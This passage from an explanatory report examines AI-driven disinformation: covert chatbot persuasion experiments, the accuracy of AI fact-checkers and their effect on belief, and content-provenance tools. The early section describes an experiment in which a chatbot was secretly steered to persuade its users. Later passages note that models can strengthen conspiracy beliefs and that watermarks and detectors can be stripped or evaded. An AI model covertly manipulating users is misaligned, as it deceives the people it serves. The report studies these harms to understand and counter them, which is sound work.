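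The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny shift, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, a moderate one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.) Velez and colleagues also translated the results into votes on a hypothetical proposal for $1,500 a month. The covert version shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate comes from an analysis they had not planned in advance, and its margin of error includes zero.

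The main obstacle was getting the subject to come up in conversation. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third had encountered the message. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% of the group had still never encountered the message.

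Attention explains only part of the difference. Among people who did receive the message, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If other effects fade at a similar rate, many laboratory figures overstate what would remain by election day.

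Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that pushed harder would probably be more persuasive in each conversation but lose more users.

How far open conversations with AI shift an electorate depends heavily on how many voters have them. If an operator drew one voter in a hundred into such a conversation and got the full 21-point effect each time, support across the electorate would move by about 0.2 points. Matching even the 1 point from the covert experiment would require nearly one voter in twenty. Most people do not seem eager for such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms.

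The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for a state campaign because it imitated a company secretly steering its own chatbot. A foreign operator with fake accounts has to find its audience first, and a stranger on social media lacks the trust that a familiar assistant may have built up. But people see political posts in their feeds without asking for them, so the operator does not have to wait for a conversation about money to turn to basic income. Velez and colleagues also told participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

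Neither team tested synthetic consensus, because each participant dealt with a single persuader. These results therefore neither support nor refute the claim by Schroeder and colleagues that AI swarms could change opinion through social pressure.

### Aims other than persuasion

Campaigns that have little effect on opinion may still succeed, because operators often have other aims, such as confusing people, making them distrust institutions or discouraging them from speaking in public. The EEAS found that the Russian incidents of 2025 were mostly attempts to distort facts and widen divisions. It fears that repeated exposure to emotional AI images will erode trust in information generally.

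A campaign that aims to create confusion or distrust still has to reach people, and EEAS's own finding of low engagement applies whatever the campaign's aim. Distrust could spread further when journalists or officials respond, as the Bolivian government did after the fake recording about La Paz's water supply. But the available accounts of that case include no measure of whether trust fell afterwards. Without one, the recording could be called a success even if people didn't believe it, because their disbelief could be counted as confusion.

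The case that these campaigns silence critics is stronger, because only one person needs to see the content. The China-linked accounts in OpenAI's June cases asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and tried to harass other Chinese commentators. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li. The user behind the Takaichi campaign also took part in mass-reporting dissidents' accounts to platforms and drafting forged materials, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. A campaign that drives a critic offline has succeeded, even though a survey of public opinion wouldn't detect it. EEAS treats this as part of a wider Chinese effort to suppress information abroad, which also uses legal and economic pressure and can extend to critics' families. The extent of the silencing is hard to measure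 because people who censor themselves seldom say so.

EEAS expects Russia's budget for state-controlled media to rise by 7% in 2026, to about €1.56 billion, and funding for influence operations to rise with it. Continued spending doesn't prove that the campaigns work, because a state can be badly informed about what it is buying. The Russian operators in Latin America claimed other people's events as their own successes in reports to a superior, who may have had no better information.

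An operation can also have large consequences even if no one knows how many minds it changed. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence pointed to a months-long campaign to help a nationalist, pro-Russian candidate. The court did so without first establishing what effect the campaign had on voters. Lahmann and colleagues count this among the cases that have raised alarm about foreign interference, but stress that the effects of such campaigns are hard to establish.

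## Asking an AI whether a claim is true

Some people who see the forged heating letter will wonder whether it is real, and many now ask a chatbot such questions. On X, they can ask publicly by tagging Grok, the platform's own chatbot, in a reply to the post. The tool effect of an AI checker depends on how often its verdicts are right and how much they change readers' minds. Researchers have studied both, but rarely together.

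### From question to verdict

An automated fact-checker has to pick out the claim, find evidence, judge the claim against it and explain the judgment (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). A chatbot does all of this within seconds or minutes, and it can make a mistake at any step.

Suppose a reader pastes in the picture of the letter and asks, "Why is the ministry cutting our heating?" The reader has assumed that the ministry sent the letter, which is the claim that needs checking. If the chatbot assumes this too, it will find real articles about gas prices and arms deliveries and use them to explain a decision the ministry never made.

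Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how misleading questions affect chatbots' accuracy. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about news the BBC had published the same day. They also rewrote some of the American questions so that each assumed one false detail. Four leading models answered 88–96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 19–70% of the altered ones. Chatbots sometimes noticed the false detail but still answered incorrectly. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the correct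 facts anyway.

Most of the mistakes happen because the chatbot's search fails to find the right source. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right subject but with different details. When it found a correct source, it almost always read it correctly. If someone asked about the heating letter during the early data void, the chatbot could find nothing useful. It might also find a genuine circular from last winter that asked heating companies to plan for shortages, and conclude that the new letter fits ministry policy.

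The language of the question also affects the search. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages that gave different figures. If a ministry publishes its denial only in a language that search engines index badly, chatbots may overlook it.

The chatbot then has to weigh what it found. Ten websites that copied the *Courier* amount to one source, and a chatbot that counts them separately will treat the story as well supported. Some chatbots do look at where a story started. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Others are less careful. In a study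 by the company Forum AI, four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A chatbot can cite an outlet without endorsing it, and NPR found that chatbots cited such outlets about as often as search engines linked to them. But in NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

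In the first hour after the letter appears, the right verdict is probably that nothing confirms the ministry sent it. A chatbot may reach that conclusion but put it far down in its answer. NPR's researchers asked Meta AI about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

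Many verdicts also give readers little to check. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, examined Grok's replies to X users who asked whether a post was true. 30% of the replies named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### How often the verdicts are right

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of AI checkers in everyday use. It covers more than 1.5 million English-language requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search tool, between February and September 2025, and compares a sample of the chatbots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The results differ between versions of the paper. In the February 2026 version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed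 with one another 64.0% of the time. In the newest version, from September 2026, which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% and 59.3% of the time, according to Wack and Warren).

Another professional would probably have had about the same agreement rate as Grok, 58%. That doesn't make Grok as good as a professional, because these figures count all disagreements equally. Two experts who differ over whether a post is false or merely misleading do less harm than a chatbot that calls a forgery genuine. Grok and Perplexity disagreed seriously in the February version, giving opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. In an earlier version, the chatbots judged true between 21% and 28% of the posts that X's Community Notes had called misleading, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales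 Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*.

NPR's test deals more directly with state propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put them to six popular chatbots in July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

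NPR compared chatbots with search engines, which readers often use instead. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Even by that lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots, although one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their failure rate. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

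NewsGuard's own audits give broadly similar figures. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at a little over 28% in January 2026. The claims change from one audit to the next, and the January audit used only ten, so these numbers don't establish a trend. Lin and Blachez (2026) also found a language gap in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. They tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, and the chatbots repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

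A checker that is right about state propaganda three times out of four is useful to someone who would otherwise guess. But all the claims in the NPR and NewsGuard tests were false, so a chatbot that always answered "false" would have earned a perfect score.

### The first hours

Chatbots can answer questions about new events well if a reliable source has already reported them. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, the best four models answered over 90% of the same-day questions correctly. The multiple-choice format helped. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, average accuracy across the six models fell from about 87% to 71%. The models could also search the web for the answers, which the BBC had published hours before. With web search switched off, models that had scored 89–97% scored only 51–61%.

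The heating letter is harder because, at first, there is no reliable report to find. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online deception, describes a similar case from June 2025 in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, got 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about the video, and Grok replied 312 times. Its answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some said the video was fake, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

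Before a Community Notes correction appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the correction within about a minute and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though a few replies still said the footage looked real. Grok's replies improved because people had worked out the answer and published it where Grok could read it.

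Accurate news can also mislead a checker. Grok judged another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, to be real because CBS, CNN and *Newsweek* were reporting real strikes on the city. Those reports made the video plausible but were not about it. True stories about gas shortages could make the heating letter seem real in the same way.

Grok has improved since 2025, but newer models make similar mistakes. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before it published its own articles on them. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. About four-fifths of those made before publication concerned pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair window that most of the models called real. The chatbots also misjudged documents. One accepted a fake council poster as official,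 and Grok treated an unrelated notice about a lease in Manchester as evidence of secret government preparations.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot work out from its count how often the chatbots fail. It also tested the models through a developer interface rather than the ordinary apps. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after the fact-checks were online, so it does not show how the website would have answered before then.

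After Full Fact published its articles, several chatbots corrected themselves, often citing them. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair window changed their answers. But two Gemini models still called a fake image of the Earth real. Grok fixed one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Extra reasoning added only 0.06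 on average, and web search helped inconsistently. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

This result is less impressive than it appears, because the summaries came from the same articles that had set the ratings. The models only had to match a claim to the right article and read it, not investigate the claim. But much of what an AI checker does for the public is find work that a reporter or fact-checker has already done and deliver it quickly, sometimes in a language the original author doesn't speak.

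In the first 40 days of the war that began in Iran on February 28, 2026, the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times over the same period, in replies in 17 languages. ASL19 publishes Factnameh and counted only replies that named it, so the figure shows how widely Factnameh's work spread, not how accurate Grok was overall. Other fact-checkers may be missing the chance to have AI tools use their work. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

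For the heating letter, the ministry's press office and the first reporter to call that office therefore matter more than the reader's choice of chatbot. Until one of them publishes something, a chatbot can do little except advise caution.

### What a verdict does to belief

A correct verdict helps only if readers heed it, and the first large experiment on whether they do had discouraging results. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each headline, and others saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT rated 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two uncertain. But it rated only three of the 20 true headlines true, four false, and 13 uncertain.

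Reading ChatGPT's assessments did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The human fact-checks did, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9.

ChatGPT 3.5 often had no information about the events in the headlines, a problem that web search has since reduced. Later experiments have been more encouraging. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, which made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Grok's reputation may explain this, since its users on X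 already lean Republican, while Perplexity's lean Democratic.

A checker's politics may matter less when the checker has no famous name. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and answered from a left-leaning point of view, and the other did the same for the right. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with one of the chatbots, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second they picked one. Most people trusted a headline more when the chatbot confirmed it and less when the chatbot rejected it, even if its politics differed from their own. That difference in politics had a small effect for some true headlines and none for false ones.

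The chatbots were right about 80–91% of the time, but participants also followed them when they were wrong.

| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines (first, second experiment) | Change in trust in false headlines (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

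When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Participants were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because they already doubted it.

The bottom row matters most for the letter's first hours. A verdict of "unverifiable" reduced trust in false headlines by well over half as much as a verdict of "false" did, so a chatbot that admits it doesn't know could still protect readers. Uncertain answers had the opposite effect in the 2024 experiment, and the wording may explain why. ChatGPT 3.5 often began by saying that a story was possible, which readers could take as partial support, while the newer chatbots put the label "Unverifiable" first. The label's effect on true headlines was inconsistent, so a checker that used it too freely could damage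 trust in real news.

These experiments probably overstate how well AI checkers work. He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to consult such sites, which made the right answer easy to find. They also paid participants to use the chatbot and measured trust immediately afterwards. Trust in a headline also differs slightly from what the tool effect measures, because someone can decide that the letter is forged and still think a little worse of the ministry.

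Longer conversations can change beliefs that people have held for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds, using evidence aimed at each person's own reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with 955 people and again reduced such beliefs, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments changed people's minds, rather than simple deference to a machine.

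A 2026 study by Costello and others, cited in He et al., found that language models were as effective at strengthening conspiracy beliefs as at weakening them.

Debunking conversations need evidence, and there is usually plenty of evidence against long-running conspiracy theories. Cameron Martel, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful against well-debunked theories and often-repeated myths, but is more limited with breaking news. A conversation would therefore be more useful against a rumour that had circulated for years, such as the claim that the ministry secretly sells the country's gas, than against a letter that appeared this morning.

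### Doubts about things that are true

To counter an operator that wants to spread distrust, a checker has to confirm true claims as well as reject false ones. Wack and Warren studied how often people ask about each. They took a 10% sample of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", which yielded 47,899 queries. After they removed queries about deleted posts and about replies to other posts, 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts remained.

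Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true. The share was similar across subjects, ranging from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. For war and geopolitics, it was 50.8%. These percentages exclude mixed verdicts, which Grok gave on about a fifth of all the posts it answered.

The verdicts are Grok's own, so they can't prove that half of the posts were accurate. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity assess 600 of the queries. Where it could reach a conclusion, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, and using its judgments instead would have put the true share at 50.2%. The two chatbots could still make the same mistakes. Some users tag Grok only to mock the poster. Wack and Warren classed about a quarter of the queries as rhetorical or as not really asking anything,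 but leaving these out raised the true share only to 53.2%.

Of the answered queries, 89.8% were about whether a claim was true, 4.6% about whether someone had said the words attributed to them, and roughly 5% about whether an image or video was authentic. The errors Full Fact found were mostly about pictures and videos, so AI checkers seem to be weakest on a kind of question that users ask fairly rarely. Users may ask it more often in wartime. DFRLab found that nearly half of Grok's posts about the 2025 Israel-Iran conflict dealt with verification and misinformation, including many fake or recycled videos.

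Human fact-checkers rarely rate claims as true. Wack and Warren examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations, and only 8% were "true". Community Notes cannot display a note saying that a post is accurate, even if users rate the note highly. In both systems, people choose what to check, and they mostly choose falsehoods. Grok instead answers whatever users ask, typically within a minute.

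The shortage of confirmations could worsen the excessive scepticism about true news that Simon and Altay described. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims but also made true ones seem less credible. Someone who sees only debunkings may reasonably conclude that most of what circulates is false. They also cite a four-country experiment in which people were more willing to engage with a correction when it confirmed something true than when it refuted something false.

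The public seems to expect an AI checker to call some claims true and others false. Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok says a claim is true, and the median answer fell between 45% and 54%, close to the real figure. The researchers could not observe whether the people who asked Grok accepted its answer.

The 2026 war in Iran showed why AI tools need to confirm real footage as well as detect fakes. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, real footage of the scene spread alongside claims that it came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings, according to ASL19.

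AI checkers also reject real footage. When Full Fact tested one Gemini model, it wrongly labelled footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and it repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. Grok once wrongly attributed a video of a London rally, shared by the Metropolitan Police, to a protest in 2020. Such errors help influence operations because readers who trust the checker will reject something real.

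The heating letter would raise the same problem a day later. Once the ministry denies sending it, the contractor can use its 400 accounts to call the denial a cover-up, or to circulate a second forgery in which the ministry admits sending the letter. Some readers will then ask a chatbot whether the denial is genuine. That should be one of the easier questions for it to answer, if the ministry has posted the denial on its own website and the chatbot's search can find it.

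## Checking where an image, video or document came from

AI checkers often misjudge pictures and videos, so a tool that examines the file itself could be more useful. Users seldom ask chatbots whether an image or video is authentic, but software can automatically check the provenance of every file in a feed. This could give provenance checks high coverage with almost no effort from readers. How much the checks help depends on what they can establish about a file.

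### How Content Credentials work

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of the energy minister with a camera that supports the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software in the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel would change the hash. The software also writes statements about the picture, such as which device took it and when. It then bundles these statements into a "claim" and signs it with a secret cryptographic key, as C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, explains. Anyone can check the signature using a matching public certificate, but only the holder of the key can produce it. The statements, claim and signature form a record called a manifest, which the camera embeds in the file.

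When a picture editor crops the photograph, the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest with a new hash and a list of the changes, and keeps the camera's manifest in the file's history. Software that doesn't support the standard either drops the record or leaves one that no longer matches the file.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, describes how a viewer then checks the record. The viewer looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signer has a valid certificate and is on a list of trusted signers, and recalculates the hash to see whether the file has changed since signing.

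If every step succeeds, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the picture can still mislead. The contractor who forged the heating letter could print it and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. The credential would accurately show that the camera took the picture, but it would be no evidence that the ministry wrote the letter.

A signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. The owner of an ordinary PC can modify any program on it, including the one that signs files, and so can sign an AI-generated image as a photo taken by a camera. Phones resist this better because their operating systems isolate programs from one another and can detect tampering. C2PA has begun to issue certificates with different security levels, but as of January 2026, Young and colleagues found no guidance on how platforms should show those levels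 to the public.

### Watermarks

Unlike a credential, which is attached to the picture, a watermark is part of the picture itself. An encoder slightly changes the pixels in a way that people can't see but a matching decoder can recognise. The watermark may identify only the company whose generator made the image, or it may contain a reference number for a stored credential, so that a viewer can recover the full record after the file has lost its own copy.

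Google had put its SynthID watermark on over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). Google announced in 2025 that anyone could use its Gemini app to check for the watermark (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), and it later added checks to its search engine and browser. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026).

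Watermarks seem to survive ordinary handling fairly well. Gowal and colleagues, who developed SynthID, found a version of it more robust to common image changes than other published methods. In a very small outside test, NewsGuard removed the visible marks from five images made with Google's AI, and Gemini still recognised all five as AI-generated.

Young and colleagues cite methods that attackers can use to strip invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound. They expect state actors to be able to defeat watermarks, credentials and fingerprints (databases of hashes for matching known files) even when companies use the best versions of all three. A public detector can help an attacker, who can keep altering an image and uploading it until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

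The detectors companies offer also vary in quality. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports 243 tests from August 2026. Seven of the providers Indicator examined seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

People may also ask the wrong tool. In a NewsGuard test, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of fake videos made by OpenAI's own video generator, Sora, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT could recognise them. OpenAI's separate verification page checks for the company's credentials and watermarks. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, because someone may have removed them.

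Young and colleagues listed 60 possible combinations of results from checking a file's credentials, watermark and fingerprint, and found that only 20 justified high confidence in the file's recorded origin. In all 20, either the file had a valid credential or its watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file, so a watermark alone was never enough for high confidence.

### Detectors that need no watermark

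Other detectors look for statistical traces that AI generators leave in their output, so they can examine files that have neither a credential nor a watermark. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their own detectors are about 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors have scored below 70% on difficult test sets. Young and colleagues also cite attacks that left some detectors catching fewer than 30% of fakes. Fake audio is especially hard to detect because voices, accents and recording quality vary so much.

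Even a good detector raises many false alarms if most of the images it examines are real. Suppose 5% of images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 images, it flags 45 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 real ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged images, or about 32%, are fake.

Improving a detector helps less than limiting it to files that are already under suspicion. If 5% of images are fake, half of the flags from a detector that is right about 95% of fakes and 95% of real images would still be wrong. If half of the files that reach a fact-checker are fake, 90% of the original detector's flags are correct. A detector is therefore much more useful to an investigator with a doubtful file than to someone who runs it on everything in a feed.

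According to Young and colleagues, people trust a detector more as it gets better, so each remaining mistake does more damage.

| Result | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential | A known party signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the scene is staged or the caption false |
| No credential | Almost nothing, while most media lack one | Everything about the file's origin |
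| Watermark found | A particular company's AI very probably made or edited the file | How much the AI changed, and whether the accompanying claim is false |
| No watermark found | The detector recognised no mark | Whether another generator made the file, or someone removed the mark |
| AI detector flags the file | It resembles AI output | Whether the flag is a false alarm |

### What platforms keep and show

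Readers see a credential only if the platform preserves and displays it. In 2025 the *Washington Post* made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a larger test of whether platforms label AI content. Platforms can do this without displaying the whole record. Indicator's reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

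Part of the problem is that companies write and read different kinds of data. IPTC, which maintains a widely used metadata standard for news photographs, found in *AI disclosure on social media* that Instagram seemed to read IPTC data but not C2PA data, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Google and OpenAI put their labels inside C2PA manifests, but Meta used ordinary IPTC fields. An image made with Google's AI could therefore be labelled on LinkedIn but not on Instagram.

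Users also lose the credentials by accident. The Decoder found that Sora's download button preserved them, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. Cropping, resizing and taking screenshots can also remove them. An operator who wants to remove a credential needs almost no technical skill.

With labelling this patchy, a reader learns very little from the absence of a label. Suppose 5% of the images on a platform are AI-generated, and the platform labels them at the rate Instagram did in Indicator's test and never labels a real image by mistake. About 4.3% of the unlabelled images would be AI-generated, only slightly less than the 5% among all images.

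How people respond is less certain. A label might make readers doubt the labelled image, make unlabelled fakes seem more credible, or both. Young and colleagues also expect people to become suspicious of genuine media without credentials as credentials spread. They left it to later work to study readers' reactions in detail. A label that identifies AI can also mislead readers about whether a story is true, because people use AI to illustrate accurate stories and real photographs to support false ones.

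A growing number of phones and cameras can attach C2PA credentials to photographs, including Google's Pixel 10 and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Apple considers C2PA helpful but still vulnerable to compromise, and has built its own system, according to Mendes (2026) in *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro's new Reference Image camera mode works*. Apple (2026) says that the iPhone 18 Pro's main sensor can sign every pixel it records. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a reference image that nobody can alter, and people can compare the ordinary photograph with it, as they might with a film negative. But users have to switch the feature on, and it works only on the two iPhone 18 Pro models, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). Most photographs in circulation will lack any such record for years, if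 only because people are slow to replace their phones.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can read. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for systems put on the market from that date. Older systems had until December 2 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), so the duty now covers both. The extra four months came from an amending regulation that the EU published on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

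California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. It applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they generate, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detector. Unlike the EU's rule, California's does not cover text.

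Further California requirements will address the places where provenance data now gets lost. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what people post, keep it where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably indicates that AI or a camera made the content. From the same month, websites that host generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that omit the required marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state must let users attach provenance data to what they capture.

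Young and colleagues criticise parts of this approach. California requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but visible marks are easy to remove and sophisticated attackers can strip hidden ones. The platform rule also covers any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, which could include unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. A platform might then show a false date to millions of people because the law requires it to display the file's provenance data.

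### Against an operator's usual material

In practice, none of these duties binds the contractor behind the heating letter. The contractor can generate the stamp with an open model on its own computers, and Young and colleagues expect malicious content from such models to have no marks. California's hosting rule may make generators that don't mark their output harder to find, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

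Even if the contractor carelessly used a commercial generator, a purely black-and-white scan might contain no watermark, because developers lack robust ways to mark such images.

The ministry can help more than the reader can, because it could sign every letter it publishes with C2PA credentials, which work with PDF files. Operators could get around this by presenting the forgery as a leak, as the Russian group in Latin America did with some of its documents. Readers don't expect a leaked letter to be a signed PDF, and may find a phone photograph of a page more convincing.

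Real footage with a false caption is sometimes easier to expose. If a video has a signed record of when it was filmed, a reader can see that it is three years old even though the caption dates it to this morning. Such a record could also have helped authenticate the footage of the girls' school in Minab. Unsigned dates are much weaker evidence because an operator can change them. A signed record doesn't help if the caption gives the correct date and place but blames the wrong army.

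Provenance checks are weakest for plain text. Most of an operation's posts and comments are too short for a reliable watermark, and paraphrasing can destroy the mark even in longer texts. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October 2026, but an operator can have another model reword a comment before posting it. A watermark also would not reveal much by itself, because many honest people use AI to polish what they write, and an AI-written comment from a real resident is not synthetic consensus.

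These tools still catch many fakes because their makers often take few precautions. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) covers 112 cases of confirmed or suspected AI content that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Watermarks or written labels helped in 36 of them. In 13 cases, the fact-checkers needed SynthID's detector to find the mark.

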